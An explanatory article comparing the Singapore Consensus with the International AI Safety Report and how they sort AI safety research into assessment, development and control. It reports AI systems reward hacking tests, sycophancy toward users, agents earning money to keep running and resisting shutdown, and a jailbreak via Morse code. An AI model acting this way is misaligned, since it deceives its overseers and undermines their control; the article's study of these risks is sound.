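# Research priority documents that sort AI safety by lifecycle stage: the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

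## What is a research priority document that sorts AI safety by lifecycle stage?

A research priority document sets out the research that a group considers most needed. Governments, companies and academics have written several for AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. One of them, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), came out of a meeting in Singapore in April 2025, where more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff discussed a common agenda. It sorts that agenda into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after deployment. The second edition, dated July 2026, adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

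A lifecycle stage is a phase in the making and use of an AI system, such as design, training, testing, release or operation. A research priority document can sort safety research by these stages, by the harm the research should prevent, or by the scientific method it uses. The Singapore Consensus mostly uses lifecycle stages. It credits this arrangement to another series, which began with the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a summary of the evidence on what AI can do, what risks it brings and how people might reduce them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs that series and helped to plan both editions of the Consensus.

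### General-purpose AI and how developers make it

Both series deal with general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. Narrow AI, such as a chess engine or the software of a self-driving car, performs only one kind. Chatbots that write text and code are the familiar example of general-purpose AI, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also includes image and video generators and the models behind some robots. It includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to many tasks. It also includes AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight, for example by operating a computer.

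A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A system is one or more models combined with other parts, such as a chat window, web access, or a filter that blocks harmful requests. Bengio used GPT-4o as an example of a model and ChatGPT as the system built around it. A year later, the example used GPT-5 instead, and ChatGPT combined several models of different sizes. The distinction matters for safety because developers can add safeguards to either the model or the system. A developer can train the model to refuse questions about weapons, or leave the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it. Someone who later downloads only the model gets the safety training without the filter.

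Both editions of the International AI Safety Report divide the path from raw data to a running product into six stages. Developers first collect data, mostly from the internet. They remove duplicates and harmful material and pay people to label part of the rest. In pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but has not yet been adapted to a particular use.

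Post-training, which the 2025 edition calls "fine-tuning", adapts the base model. Developers give the model tasks, mark its answers as good or bad, and update the weights to favour what worked. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback when people mark the answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when a program can check them, as in mathematics or coding. Developers test throughout and keep training until the results satisfy them. Neither edition lists testing as one of its six stages.

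The next stage is system integration. Developers join the model to its interface, filters and tools, again testing as they go, and typically finish by writing a system card, a report on how they built the system, what it can do and how it performed in tests. They then deploy the system, either externally to customers or the public, or internally to their own staff. Bengio notes that very little is publicly known about internal deployment. He also warns against confusing deployment with model release, in which a developer hands over the model itself for others to study, modify or build into their own products. An open-weight release lets anyone download the weights. Monitoring follows deployment. Developers watch inputs and outputs, collect complaints and measurements, and update the system, sometimes with another round of fine-tuning.

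That last step sends a finished product back to an earlier stage, so in practice the stages don't always run in order. Bengio presented them as distinct in 2025, and the 2026 edition of the Report adds that they often overlap and repeat. Different firms may also handle different stages. For example, a company that sells a customer-service chatbot may rent the underlying model from another firm and never see the training data.

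Sorting research by stage is useful to policymakers because each stage depends on different resources. Bengio and colleagues explain in the 2026 Report that restricting access to computer chips affects pre-training most, whereas a change in labour costs affects data labelling. A limitation of sorting by stage is that risks can enter at many points, and they conclude that this makes the best place to intervene hard to identify.

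### How a priority document differs from its neighbours

The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report cover many of the same topics, but they have different purposes. The Report summarizes the research on a question, including how strong it is and where experts disagree, and neither edition recommends specific policies. A priority document builds on that kind of summary to recommend what researchers should do next. Bengio and colleagues aptly describe the 2026 Consensus as an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report.

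The two kinds of document overlap. Bengio listed questions on which he said researchers broadly agree that progress would help, such as how general-purpose models work internally and how to design them to behave reliably. The 2026 edition of the Report notes gaps in the evidence to guide future research. But a list of gaps gives less direction than a list of priorities, because a real gap may not be worth filling first.

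A survey paper reviews the published work in a field, mainly for other researchers, and presents only its authors' views. It covers a topic when there is literature to review. A topic may deserve space in a priority document because hardly anyone has worked on it and somebody should.

A policy proposal asks a government or company to adopt a rule, such as a duty to report accidents. Bengio and colleagues state that the 2026 Consensus is "not a policy document", but they attach a note that translates its research areas into policy domains for people who fund research, write standards or coordinate between countries. Their executive summary comes closer to advocacy than the disclaimer suggests. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers face stronger incentives and accountability for using them.

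The organisers of the 2025 Singapore Conference on AI aimed to identify valuable research areas and prioritise them, according to the page for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They call the result a living document, open to comment from researchers everywhere. In *Strengthening global AI safety*, officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a state agency whose staff helped coordinate the writing, refer to a "practical, shared research agenda". A group of 100 people will find it much easier to identify research areas than to rank them.

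### The four texts

The International AI Safety Report goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a shared account of the science. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the next summit in Paris. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, nominated members of its advisory panel. (Those nominators add up to 33, which is probably why Song and colleagues write that "33 governments" backed the Report.)

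The Singapore meeting followed on 26 April 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that representatives of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic attended. It quoted Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped write the Consensus, as saying that the Paris summit had given people the mistaken idea that there was no agreement about AI safety. A committee of eight, including Bengio, Tegmark, Dawn Song of UC Berkeley and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University, wrote a draft, and the participants commented on it. The finished text went online on 8 May 2025, the date on a short notice from Singapore's AI safety institute, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2025). The contributors spoke for themselves and not necessarily for their employers, so a company scientist's name on the list does not commit the company to anything.

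*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the second edition of the Report, was published in February 2026 and has a narrower scope than the first. It focuses on what it calls emerging risks, those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and excludes from its scope bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. Its abstract counts 29 nations on the advisory panel, down from 30, and the United States is the one missing from the new membership list.

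The second Singapore meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. The organiser's page, IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, gives 17 May as the start date. It also wrongly dates the first meeting to May 2025, the month the Consensus came out. All eight members of the original committee stayed, and six people joined, including Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei are among the contributors for the first time. American developers were represented from the start, but China's contributors in 2025 came mainly from universities and research institutes.

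The Consensus is much shorter than the International AI Safety Report. The last column below gives rough lengths. The entry for the 2026 Consensus is based on the contents list in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026).

| Text | Authors | Date | Who took part | References begin on page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Bengio | January 2025 | 96 experts; panel nominated by 30 countries and 3 organisations | 230 |
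| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Song and colleagues | 8 May 2025 | over 100 participants from 11 countries | 33 |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | over 100 experts; panel nominated by 29 countries and 3 organisations | 157 |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Bengio and colleagues | July 2026 | over 100 participants from 13 countries | 53 |

The 2026 Consensus also has a companion report of about 30 pages on AI agents. It sets out ten principles for managing their risks, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs, and describes how companies apply them. It groups the principles into design and development, testing and deployment, and operation and monitoring, which follows the life of a system more literally than the main report does.

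### Scope and areas of the Singapore Consensus

Both editions of the Consensus cover technical research that aims to make general-purpose AI more trustworthy, not just more powerful, and both leave out AI policy research. Their scope therefore includes how to run an audit that gives a valid result, but not how to write a law that requires audits. Song and colleagues add that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for the overall safety of AI. The distinction between technical and policy research is not always clear, since one subsection of the 2026 edition covers institutions for AI agents, which are not a purely technical subject.

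Risk assessment means finding out how severe and how likely a harm is. Development means specifying, building and verifying a system before deployment. Control here means monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. Societal resilience means preparing society to withstand AI failures and misuse and to respond when they happen. It was a subsection of control in 2025 and became a separate area in 2026.

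The choice of headings could affect which research gets funded. *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (Teo, 2026), given by Singapore's minister for digital development at the May 2026 meeting, says that the organisers had received encouraging offers of funding for research projects prioritised through the Consensus. It names neither the donors nor the sums. Bengio and colleagues also hope that the 2026 edition will inform research funding. A foundation that set up one grant programme for each area would have had three programmes under the 2025 edition. It could easily have assigned no programme officer to research on societal resilience, which took up a single page at the end of the control chapter. Under the 2026 edition, it would set up a fourth programme for that research. Bengio and colleagues made the change because misuse and malfunctions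 had grown, but a funder who read only the table of contents would respond to the new heading regardless of the reason for it.

A new researcher can use the headings to judge which problems belong together and whose papers to read next. Sorting by stage can make this awkward, since a topic such as AI-assisted cyberattacks has no area of its own. In their note on policy domains, Bengio and colleagues direct readers interested in that topic to passages on capability tests under risk assessment, on openly released models under development, and on faster repair of vulnerable software under societal resilience. The note covers seven such domains, including child safety, mental health, and biological and chemical security, so the 2026 edition in effect has a second index to the same research, arranged largely by what could go wrong.

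## Where did the division into assessment, development and control come from?

The three areas of the 2025 Singapore Consensus come mainly from the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. The Report's chapter on risk management has separate sections on assessing risks, training trustworthy models, and monitoring models in use. The steps within the development area are older. Systems engineers had long specified a product, built it and then checked it, and in 2015 Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who later helped to plan the Consensus, applied the engineers' terms to AI. Their paper had a heading for control but none for risk assessment.

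### Verification and validation

Systems engineers, who design complicated products such as aircraft and large software, write a specification, which is a precise description of what a system should do. They then build a system to meet it and check the result in two ways. Verification checks whether the system meets the specification, and validation checks whether the specification and the system meet the real need. Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, expressed verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

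A system can pass verification but fail validation. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016, first published in *AI Magazine* in 2015) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose designers tell it to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can empty its own container, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. It passes verification because it meets its specification. It fails validation because the specification should have required a clean floor, which is what the owner wanted.

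In the paper, verification results have the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even when such a result is correct, the system can still do harm. φ may be false in the real world, for example if a car's designers assume that every other driver stops at a red light. Or ψ may be the wrong requirement, as with the vacuum cleaner. Nobody can prove that ψ is right, because "beneficial" has no formal definition to compare it with.

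AI also makes φ harder to write down. Programmers know how the computer running ordinary software behaves, but a robot's designers only partly know its surroundings. If the system learns, they don't fully know its future behaviour either. Statistical learning theory offers some guarantees, but Russell and colleagues note that these mostly hold under unrealistic conditions and need impractically large samples even then.

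Song and colleagues built the development area of the 2025 Consensus on this cycle of specification and validation, design and implementation, and verification, which they call a "classic safety engineering framework". Their glossary repeats Boehm's questions in the past tense ("did I build the right system?") without attribution. In the 2015 paper, verification meant proving that a system has certain formal properties, but the Consensus broadens it to include any qualitative or quantitative justification for believing that a system meets its specification. They needed a broader meaning because, as they concede, current methods cannot give strong guarantees about the most advanced AI systems.

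Validation belongs to more than one step of the cycle. The Consensus groups it with specification, at the start of development, but its definition also includes checking the final system. Trials of how a finished system affects real users come under risk assessment instead.

The word "control" also comes from engineering. It means managing a system's behaviour to get a desired outcome despite disturbances, often through a feedback loop, as a thermostat does with a heater. Song and colleagues cite Ashby's law of requisite variety, from cybernetics, the study of such loops. They take it to mean that a controller must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls to guarantee safety. On that reading, a simple filter is unlikely to guarantee the safety of a large AI model.

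### The research priorities of 2015

The 2015 paper grew out of a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Attendees contributed to the draft, which became the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. The paper's short-term priorities cover economics, law and ethics, and computer science, while its long-term priorities concern systems that might surpass people at most mental tasks. The computer science and long-term sections use the same four headings. The table shows what became of each heading.

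| Heading in 2015 | Question in 2015 | Place in the 2025 Consensus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Last part of development |
| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | First part of development, as "validation" |
| Security | None; the definition is preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties" | No heading of its own |
| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" | A separate area |

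Russell and colleagues chose the headings to match different ways a system can fail. It may break its specification, follow a bad one, be compromised by an attacker, or go wrong in a way its operators cannot correct. Only control refers to a time, since they define it as keeping meaningful human control after the system begins to operate. The Singapore Consensus uses much of the same vocabulary for phases of work, with verification and validation as steps of development and control as what happens afterwards.

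Security probably lost its own heading because of this change. Attackers can strike at any phase, so defense against them doesn't fit under a single one. The Consensus has "secure" in the title of its development area and covers resistance to attack there, in both training and testing. It puts secure access for outside auditors under risk assessment. Its control area covers the containment of dangerous systems, which the 2015 paper treated as a security problem.

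The Consensus also uses the word "validity", but with a different meaning. Its glossary defines validity as how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. A benchmark has poor validity if a model can score well on it by exploiting the multiple-choice format.

The two documents use the word "control" for partly different problems. In 2015 the near-term concern was vehicles and weapons, including how to hand over safely between, for example, an automated car and its driver. Self-driving cars, a frequent example in the 2015 paper, are narrow AI, so they fall outside the main focus of the Consensus. The Consensus keeps more of the long-term concern. Russell and colleagues explain that a system which picks the best actions for completing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot complete the task once it is off. They wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which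 let people shut them down or change their purpose. The control category in the Consensus includes off-switches and ways to override a system, along with newer subjects such as spotting users who misuse a chatbot.

Good but circumstantial evidence suggests that the Consensus drew directly on the 2015 paper. The Consensus does not include the paper among the dozen or so research frameworks it names as sources, and two groups of writers could easily have borrowed Boehm's questions independently. But both texts also quote the same sentence, from a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, about society rejecting autonomous agents that nobody can credibly make safe. Tegmark co-wrote the 2015 paper and coordinated the writing of the Consensus, which makes coincidence unlikely.

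The Consensus excludes policy research, so it leaves out much of the paper, including proposals to study basic income, liability for self-driving cars and whether a ban on autonomous weapons could work. The paper's computer science headings cover building and fixing systems, but none covers estimating how dangerous a system is. The Consensus got its assessment area from the International AI Safety Report.

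### The risk management chapter of January 2025

The January 2025 Report covers ways of reducing risk in a chapter called "Technical approaches to risk management", which has four main sections.

Section 3.1 is an overview, in which Bengio divides risk management into five stages:

- Risk identification finds and describes risks, for example by threat modelling, in which analysts work out who might attack a system and how.
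- Risk assessment works out the nature and level of a risk, for example by red-teaming, in which testers play the part of an attacker.
- Risk evaluation compares that level with a threshold to decide whether it is acceptable.
- Risk mitigation reduces the risk. One method is to require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting.
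- Risk governance connects these decisions to an organisation's strategy and makes people accountable for them, for example by protecting whistleblowers.

The overview also borrows from older industries. Some nuclear regulators require reactor operators to estimate the probability of certain accidents and keep it below a set limit. Bengio notes that this lets a publicly accountable body decide how much risk is acceptable. This practice is not yet usual for AI, where the probabilities are much harder to estimate.

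Section 3.2 covers the technical and then the societal difficulties of managing AI risk. Section 3.3, "Risk identification and assessment", includes methods such as uplift studies, which measure how much better people can do a harmful task with an AI system than without it. Section 3.4, "Risk mitigation and monitoring", has three parts: "Training more trustworthy models" (3.4.1), "Monitoring and intervention" (3.4.2) and "Technical methods for privacy" (3.4.3).

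The three areas of the 2025 Consensus match sections 3.3, 3.4.1 and 3.4.2 of the Report, in that order. The Consensus lists the matching section number under each area's title and subtitles the control area "Monitoring & Intervention". Many of the same people worked on both texts. Besides Bengio, three of the eight Consensus planners (Russell, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang) were senior advisers on the Report. Sören Mindermann, the Report's scientific lead, and Stephen Casper, one of its writers, helped Tegmark coordinate the writing of the Consensus.

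The Consensus combines the stages of risk management with the stages of an AI system's life. Risk assessment is a stage only of risk management. The Consensus splits mitigation, another stage of risk management, into development and control, according to whether the work is done before or after deployment. It includes identification and evaluation in assessment, and leaves out policy and most of governance.

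This makes it a little misleading to list risk assessment first. It comes first only in the sense that later decisions depend on it. Bengio insists that developers should start assessing risks at the earliest design stage, before they have a model. They also have to repeat the work, because a little fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's abilities in a particular field.

### The key updates and the edition of February 2026

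The Report's organisers published two shorter texts between the full editions. In *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update*, published in October 2025, Bengio (2025) explained that AI was changing too quickly for one publication a year, sometimes significantly within weeks. That update covers capabilities and their implications for risk. *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (2025), subtitled "Technical Safeguards and Risk Management", followed in November. It covers both technical and non-technical practices, so its scope is wider than the title of the January chapter suggests.

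The February 2026 edition keeps that wider scope in a chapter titled "Risk management". Section 3.1, "Technical and institutional challenges", describes ten problems, grouped into gaps in scientific understanding, information that developers have and others lack, market failures, and the difficulty of coordinating institutions. Section 3.2, "Risk management practices", covers how organisations identify, assess and reduce risks. These practices include Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, documents in which companies describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Section 3.3 is "Technical safeguards and monitoring", and Section 3.4, "Open-weight models", covers a subject that the 2025 edition had placed in its chapter on risks. Section 3.5, "Building societal resilience", corresponds to the fourth area of the 2026 Consensus.

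The 2026 Report drops the separate headings for training and monitoring, on which the Consensus had built two of its three areas. Bengio and colleagues describe its technical safeguards as working at the level of the model, the system or the wider ecosystem. These levels divide safeguards by where they sit, not by when someone applies them. A filter around a chatbot, for example, is a system-level safeguard both while engineers are designing it and after customers start using the chatbot. The 2026 Consensus nevertheless kept development and control separate, and it still credits its structure to the 2025 Report.

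It also mixes up the chapter numbers. The next table compares the chapter named under each area with the contents lists of the two Reports.

| Area | Chapter named by the Consensus | That number in the January 2025 Report | That number in the February 2026 Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | 3.3 (both editions) | Risk identification and assessment | Technical safeguards and monitoring |
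| Development | 3.4.1 (both editions) | Training more trustworthy models | Not listed; 3.4 is Open-weight models |
| Control | 3.4.2 (2025 edition) | Monitoring and intervention | Not listed |
| Control | 3.3.2 (2026 edition) | Not listed | Not listed |
| Societal resilience | 3.5 (2026 edition) | Not listed | Building societal resilience |

All three references in the 2025 Consensus are correct. Of the four in the 2026 Consensus, those for risk assessment and development fit only the older Report, and the one for societal resilience fits only the newer one. The reference for control fits neither. It may refer to an unnumbered part of Section 3.3 in the newer Report, which covers monitoring, or it may be a mistake for 3.4.2. Only the reference for societal resilience specifies an edition. The reference for risk assessment is to Section 3.3, but in the newer Report that section is about safeguards,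 and risk assessment is in Section 3.2. For development and control, the nearest match in the newer Report is Section 3.3, with Section 3.4 for open-weight models.

### Why a summary of evidence needs different headings

Governments often have to make decisions about AI before they know how dangerous it is. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench a measure that does not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

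Acting early can go wrong, as some current rules show. They apply to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power, but developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold does not count. Waiting is also risky, especially with open-weight models. Bengio points out that nobody can recall every copy of a model once people have downloaded it, and that even Llama 3.1 405B, a leading open-weight model at the time, fits on a USB stick. If evidence of danger arrives after a model's release, it is too late to undo the release.

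The January 2025 Report was itself an example of the dilemma. Writing ended on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had scored well above earlier models on tests of programming and of abstract and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note admitting that until recently he had thought one of these results was out of reach. He also warned that there was no evidence yet about o3's real-world effects.

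Such evidence is slow to arrive partly because tests before deployment can miss what happens afterwards. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. These models still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Developers also keep much of what they know about their training data and internal tests private. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to write and put into effect.

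A report meant to help policymakers with this dilemma needs sections on why evidence is scarce and why companies may underinvest in safety. For example, the section on market failures discusses harms to people other than the developer and its customers, and the difficulty of deciding who is legally liable when several firms contributed to a system. A heading like that would be little help to a computer scientist looking for a project, so a research agenda needs headings under which someone could propose an experiment or build a tool.

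The two kinds of text also treat the same finding differently. Bengio reports that methods for making open-weight models resist tampering are at an early stage and greatly reduce efficiency, stability and performance on harmless tasks. Song and colleagues agree that these methods are weak, since a few dozen steps of fine-tuning on harmful data can often undo them, but also suggest what to try next, such as changing how developers pre-train models or training them on false but harmless information about dangerous subjects.

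The evidence dilemma is also a good reason to make risk assessment a separate research area. To address the dilemma, Song and colleagues recommend assessing risks early, using methods from nuclear safety and aircraft control that are still rare in AI. They note that such methods mattered in past debates over smoking and the ozone layer. Better methods would give governments usable evidence sooner, whereas a summary can only report existing evidence.

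### Report topics with no matching area

Several sections of the Report have no counterpart among the areas of the Consensus. These include the overview of risk management and the sections on general challenges in both editions, although the Consensus takes up some of the scientific problems they describe, such as unreliable tests. Market failures and coordination between governments fall outside its technical scope. The Consensus partly covers the practices of organisations, since its section on risk assessment includes the study of whether a company has a process for passing worrying test results to its senior managers.

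The omission of the privacy section is harder to explain, because the section covers technical methods. The January 2025 Report gave it about six pages, at the same level as training and monitoring. Song and colleagues turned those two sections into areas but left out privacy, and they give no reason when they explain the structure. The 2025 Consensus does list privacy among the effects that field tests should measure. The agenda therefore has an obvious place for research on how often chatbots leak personal data, but not for research on training methods that prevent the leaks. By the time of the second Consensus, the newest edition of the Report no longer had a privacy section.

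## What does the 2025 Singapore Consensus put in each of its three areas?

The 2025 Singapore Consensus has six pages on risk assessment, eleven on development and seven on control. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), who coordinated the writing, cover dozens of methods in those pages. They explain most of them in a paragraph or less and usually add what researchers still have to work out. The areas overlap, so some methods, such as a filter around a chatbot, could go under more than one.

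Suppose a company worries that its chatbot might help someone carry out a biological attack. Measuring how much the chatbot helps is risk assessment, building it to help less is development, and watching for people who try to get that help anyway is control.

### Risk assessment

The Consensus starts with thresholds, the levels of risk at which a developer has to act, because risk assessments are meant to inform decisions. Companies often tie a threshold to a measurable result, such as a test score. If the chatbot turns out to give attackers substantial help, its developer may have to add safeguards or hold back the release. Tegmark and colleagues count well-defined thresholds as an area of mutual interest, meaning research that rivals can share without losing much competitive advantage.

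The easiest way to test the chatbot is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules. An audit is a broader examination, often by outsiders, that may combine benchmarks with hands-on testing and a review of the developer's methods. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, cite research in which leading models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology protocols. That is alarming, but benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Their results can also depend on trivial choices. Tegmark and colleagues mention a study in which tests of AI systems' values gave very different answers after simple changes to the experiment. They want tests to update automatically and evaluators to keep test materials secure, since a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to do well on them.

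An uplift study measures the help directly. Researchers give one group of people access to an AI system and another group no access, then set both the same task. The uplift is the difference between their results. The Consensus classes these studies as field tests, together with trials of how chatbots affect users' mental health. It compares field tests to drug trials, which start small and controlled and then expand to more realistic settings. Its example from biology is OpenAI's testing of its o1 model.

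*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a much more demanding study, a randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers split novices equally between a group that could use large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, and a group that used the internet. Both groups attempted five laboratory tasks modelled on reverse genetics, which studies organisms by altering their genes, during 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The internet group makes the comparison realistic because an attacker without a chatbot would still have a search engine. The researchers registered the trial before it began, which makes it harder to choose a question that suits the results afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority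 over the design.

Other researchers kept to tasks that people can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer coding tasks, typically one each. Studies like this are easier to organise than laboratory trials, but a written answer doesn't show whether the person could do the work in a laboratory. Laboratory trials can show that, but models change while they run. The Cambridge paper came out in February 2026 and tested models from the middle of 2025. A developer who has to decide next month whether to release a new model can't wait for one.

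The Consensus discusses such gaps under metrology, the science of measurement. Tegmark and colleagues write that current benchmarks and audits are often weak in three kinds of validity:

- Internal validity means that a test measures a real capability and not an accident of the test. A chatbot that saw the virology questions during training may score well and still fail on new ones.
- External validity means that the results carry over to real use. Excellent exam answers may be little help to a novice with a contaminated sample.
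- Construct validity means that a test captures the abstract concept it is supposed to measure, such as deception or power-seeking. "Dangerous biological knowledge" is also an abstract concept, and two experts could write quite different tests for it.

Measurements also need to be precise and repeatable. If a test's results vary widely from run to run, a careful developer has to set the threshold well below the level it considers dangerous. Better measurement would allow smaller safety margins. Insurers already have methods for quantifying risk, but these work best for harms with a price, and they can miss harms that arise when several risks interact.

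Outside testers need access to a system that its developer wants to protect. The Consensus's ideal is a double-blind arrangement, in which testers cannot directly access the model's weights and the developer cannot know exactly which tests they run. This protects the developer's intellectual property and keeps the developer from preparing the model for the tests. For biology tests, it would also keep hazardous questions from circulating. Tegmark and colleagues consider such infrastructure feasible, but they leave open how much access each kind of test requires, and the engineering still has to be done.

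Testers also have to distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is how readily it does so. A chatbot that knows how to make a pathogen but always refuses to explain has the capability without the propensity. Such refusals may be less reliable than they look. One system consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, and nobody discovered this until after its release. Tegmark and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot rule out that a system has a given harmful capability.

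That limitation now has practical consequences. According to Casper and Mindermann, several developers report that they can no longer use their tests to rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. Developers have added safeguards to models with that rating, and others are close to releasing similarly capable models with open weights. Casper and Mindermann warn that a major attack using AI may be possible "within months or years", but they cite no study for that timescale.

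The Consensus recommends techniques from older industries, such as event tree analysis and the Delphi method, for harms that have not happened yet. In event tree analysis, analysts start with one event, such as a user getting past a chatbot's filter, and estimate the probability of each thing that could follow. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates anonymously, see how the rest of the group answered, and revise. Forecasters can also study how people use AI now, which can give early warning of a problem. Casper and Mindermann describe an analysis of posts on a ChatGPT forum in which talk of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it.

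A system safety assessment covers the people and equipment around a model as well as the model itself. It checks whether everything still works safely when an employee makes a mistake, an insider causes trouble or a component fails. For example, a chatbot filter gives little protection if a careless engineer can switch it off.

The last topic in this area is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. People might hand over control gradually, or a system might actively undermine it. Assessors look for capabilities such as evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money and computing power, and doing AI research, and for signs that a system uses them against its developer's wishes. Some experts consider loss of control implausible within the next several years, while others consider it likely. Tegmark and colleagues suggest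 estimating the probability that each promising method of control would work.

The 2025 Singapore Consensus judged that existing systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control. Casper and Mindermann repeat that sentence word for word in 2026 but cite the January 2025 International AI Safety Report for it, so it is poor evidence about models released since then. They also cite newer, less reassuring evidence, including agents that earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running and experiments on whether agents can copy themselves or resist shutdown. They treat the experiments as evidence about separate capabilities, not as proof that today's systems could escape control altogether.

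### Development: specification and validation

Specifying what the chatbot should do is already difficult. A rule against discussing dangerous microbes would be fairly easy to check, but it would make the chatbot useless to doctors and biology students. A rule against helping with weapons is better in principle but harder to apply, because the same laboratory protocol can serve a vaccine researcher and an attacker, and an attacker can split a project into questions that each look harmless. Tegmark and colleagues think developers need to understand how people misuse AI to set sensible boundaries. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish their specifications, and Casper and Mindermann call this an emerging best practice.

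A system can also follow its specification too literally, which researchers call reward hacking. In one case, an AI system looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. Similarly, chatbots trained to win users' approval can learn to agree with whatever users believe, which researchers call sycophancy. The 2025 edition lists sycophancy as one example of a faulty specification. By 2026, Casper and Mindermann were linking sycophancy to mental health crises and suicides among users. They add that OpenAI's tests reportedly missed excessive sycophancy in its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

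One proposed remedy is the assistance game, in which the system treats the user's goal as unknown and tries to infer it. This is difficult because people's preferences change, depend on context and sometimes contradict each other. The Singapore Consensus calls for systems that adapt to these changes and methods that help people examine their own preferences. Red teams usually attack a finished system, but the Consensus suggests they could also look for loopholes in the specification, the rules that developers use to train the system.

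In this part, Tegmark and colleagues write that AI systems can have consistent values their developers did not expect, and that some widely used systems value their own existence above human well-being. This claim deserves some scepticism, because they also write that scientists largely don't know what coherent goals or values these systems have, if any, and they cite the study in which the results of value tests changed with the experimental design. The corresponding passage of the 2026 edition omits the claim.

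When a system has many stakeholders, knowing exactly what each person wants is not enough, because their wishes can conflict. A virologist may want the chatbot to give detailed answers that alarm the people living near her laboratory. Tegmark and colleagues call such conflicts "fundamentally unsolvable" but note that institutions routinely manage them, for example by voting. They suggest that researchers use social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, and study how systems could learn to follow the law.

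### Development: design and implementation

The most direct way to keep a chatbot from explaining dangerous biology is to leave that material out of its training data. However, pre-training datasets are too large for people to check by hand, and they contain text in many languages. In 2025 the evidence for filtering them was mixed, because harmful data sometimes made the model safer and sometimes less safe. The evidence has since become stronger, at least in biology. Casper and Mindermann cite an experiment in which removing text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as methods applied after pre-training did. They caution that researchers don't yet know which other capabilities filtering can prevent.

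Developers also train models to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. In adversarial training, they search for inputs that make the model misbehave, train it to respond properly to those inputs, and search again. Tegmark and colleagues call this the main technique for making models robust to attack, but attackers still succeed routinely. Casper and Mindermann report that a later competition produced over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial systems. They add that developers' efforts have greatly increased the work an attacker has to do, which could stop attackers unwilling to put in much effort.

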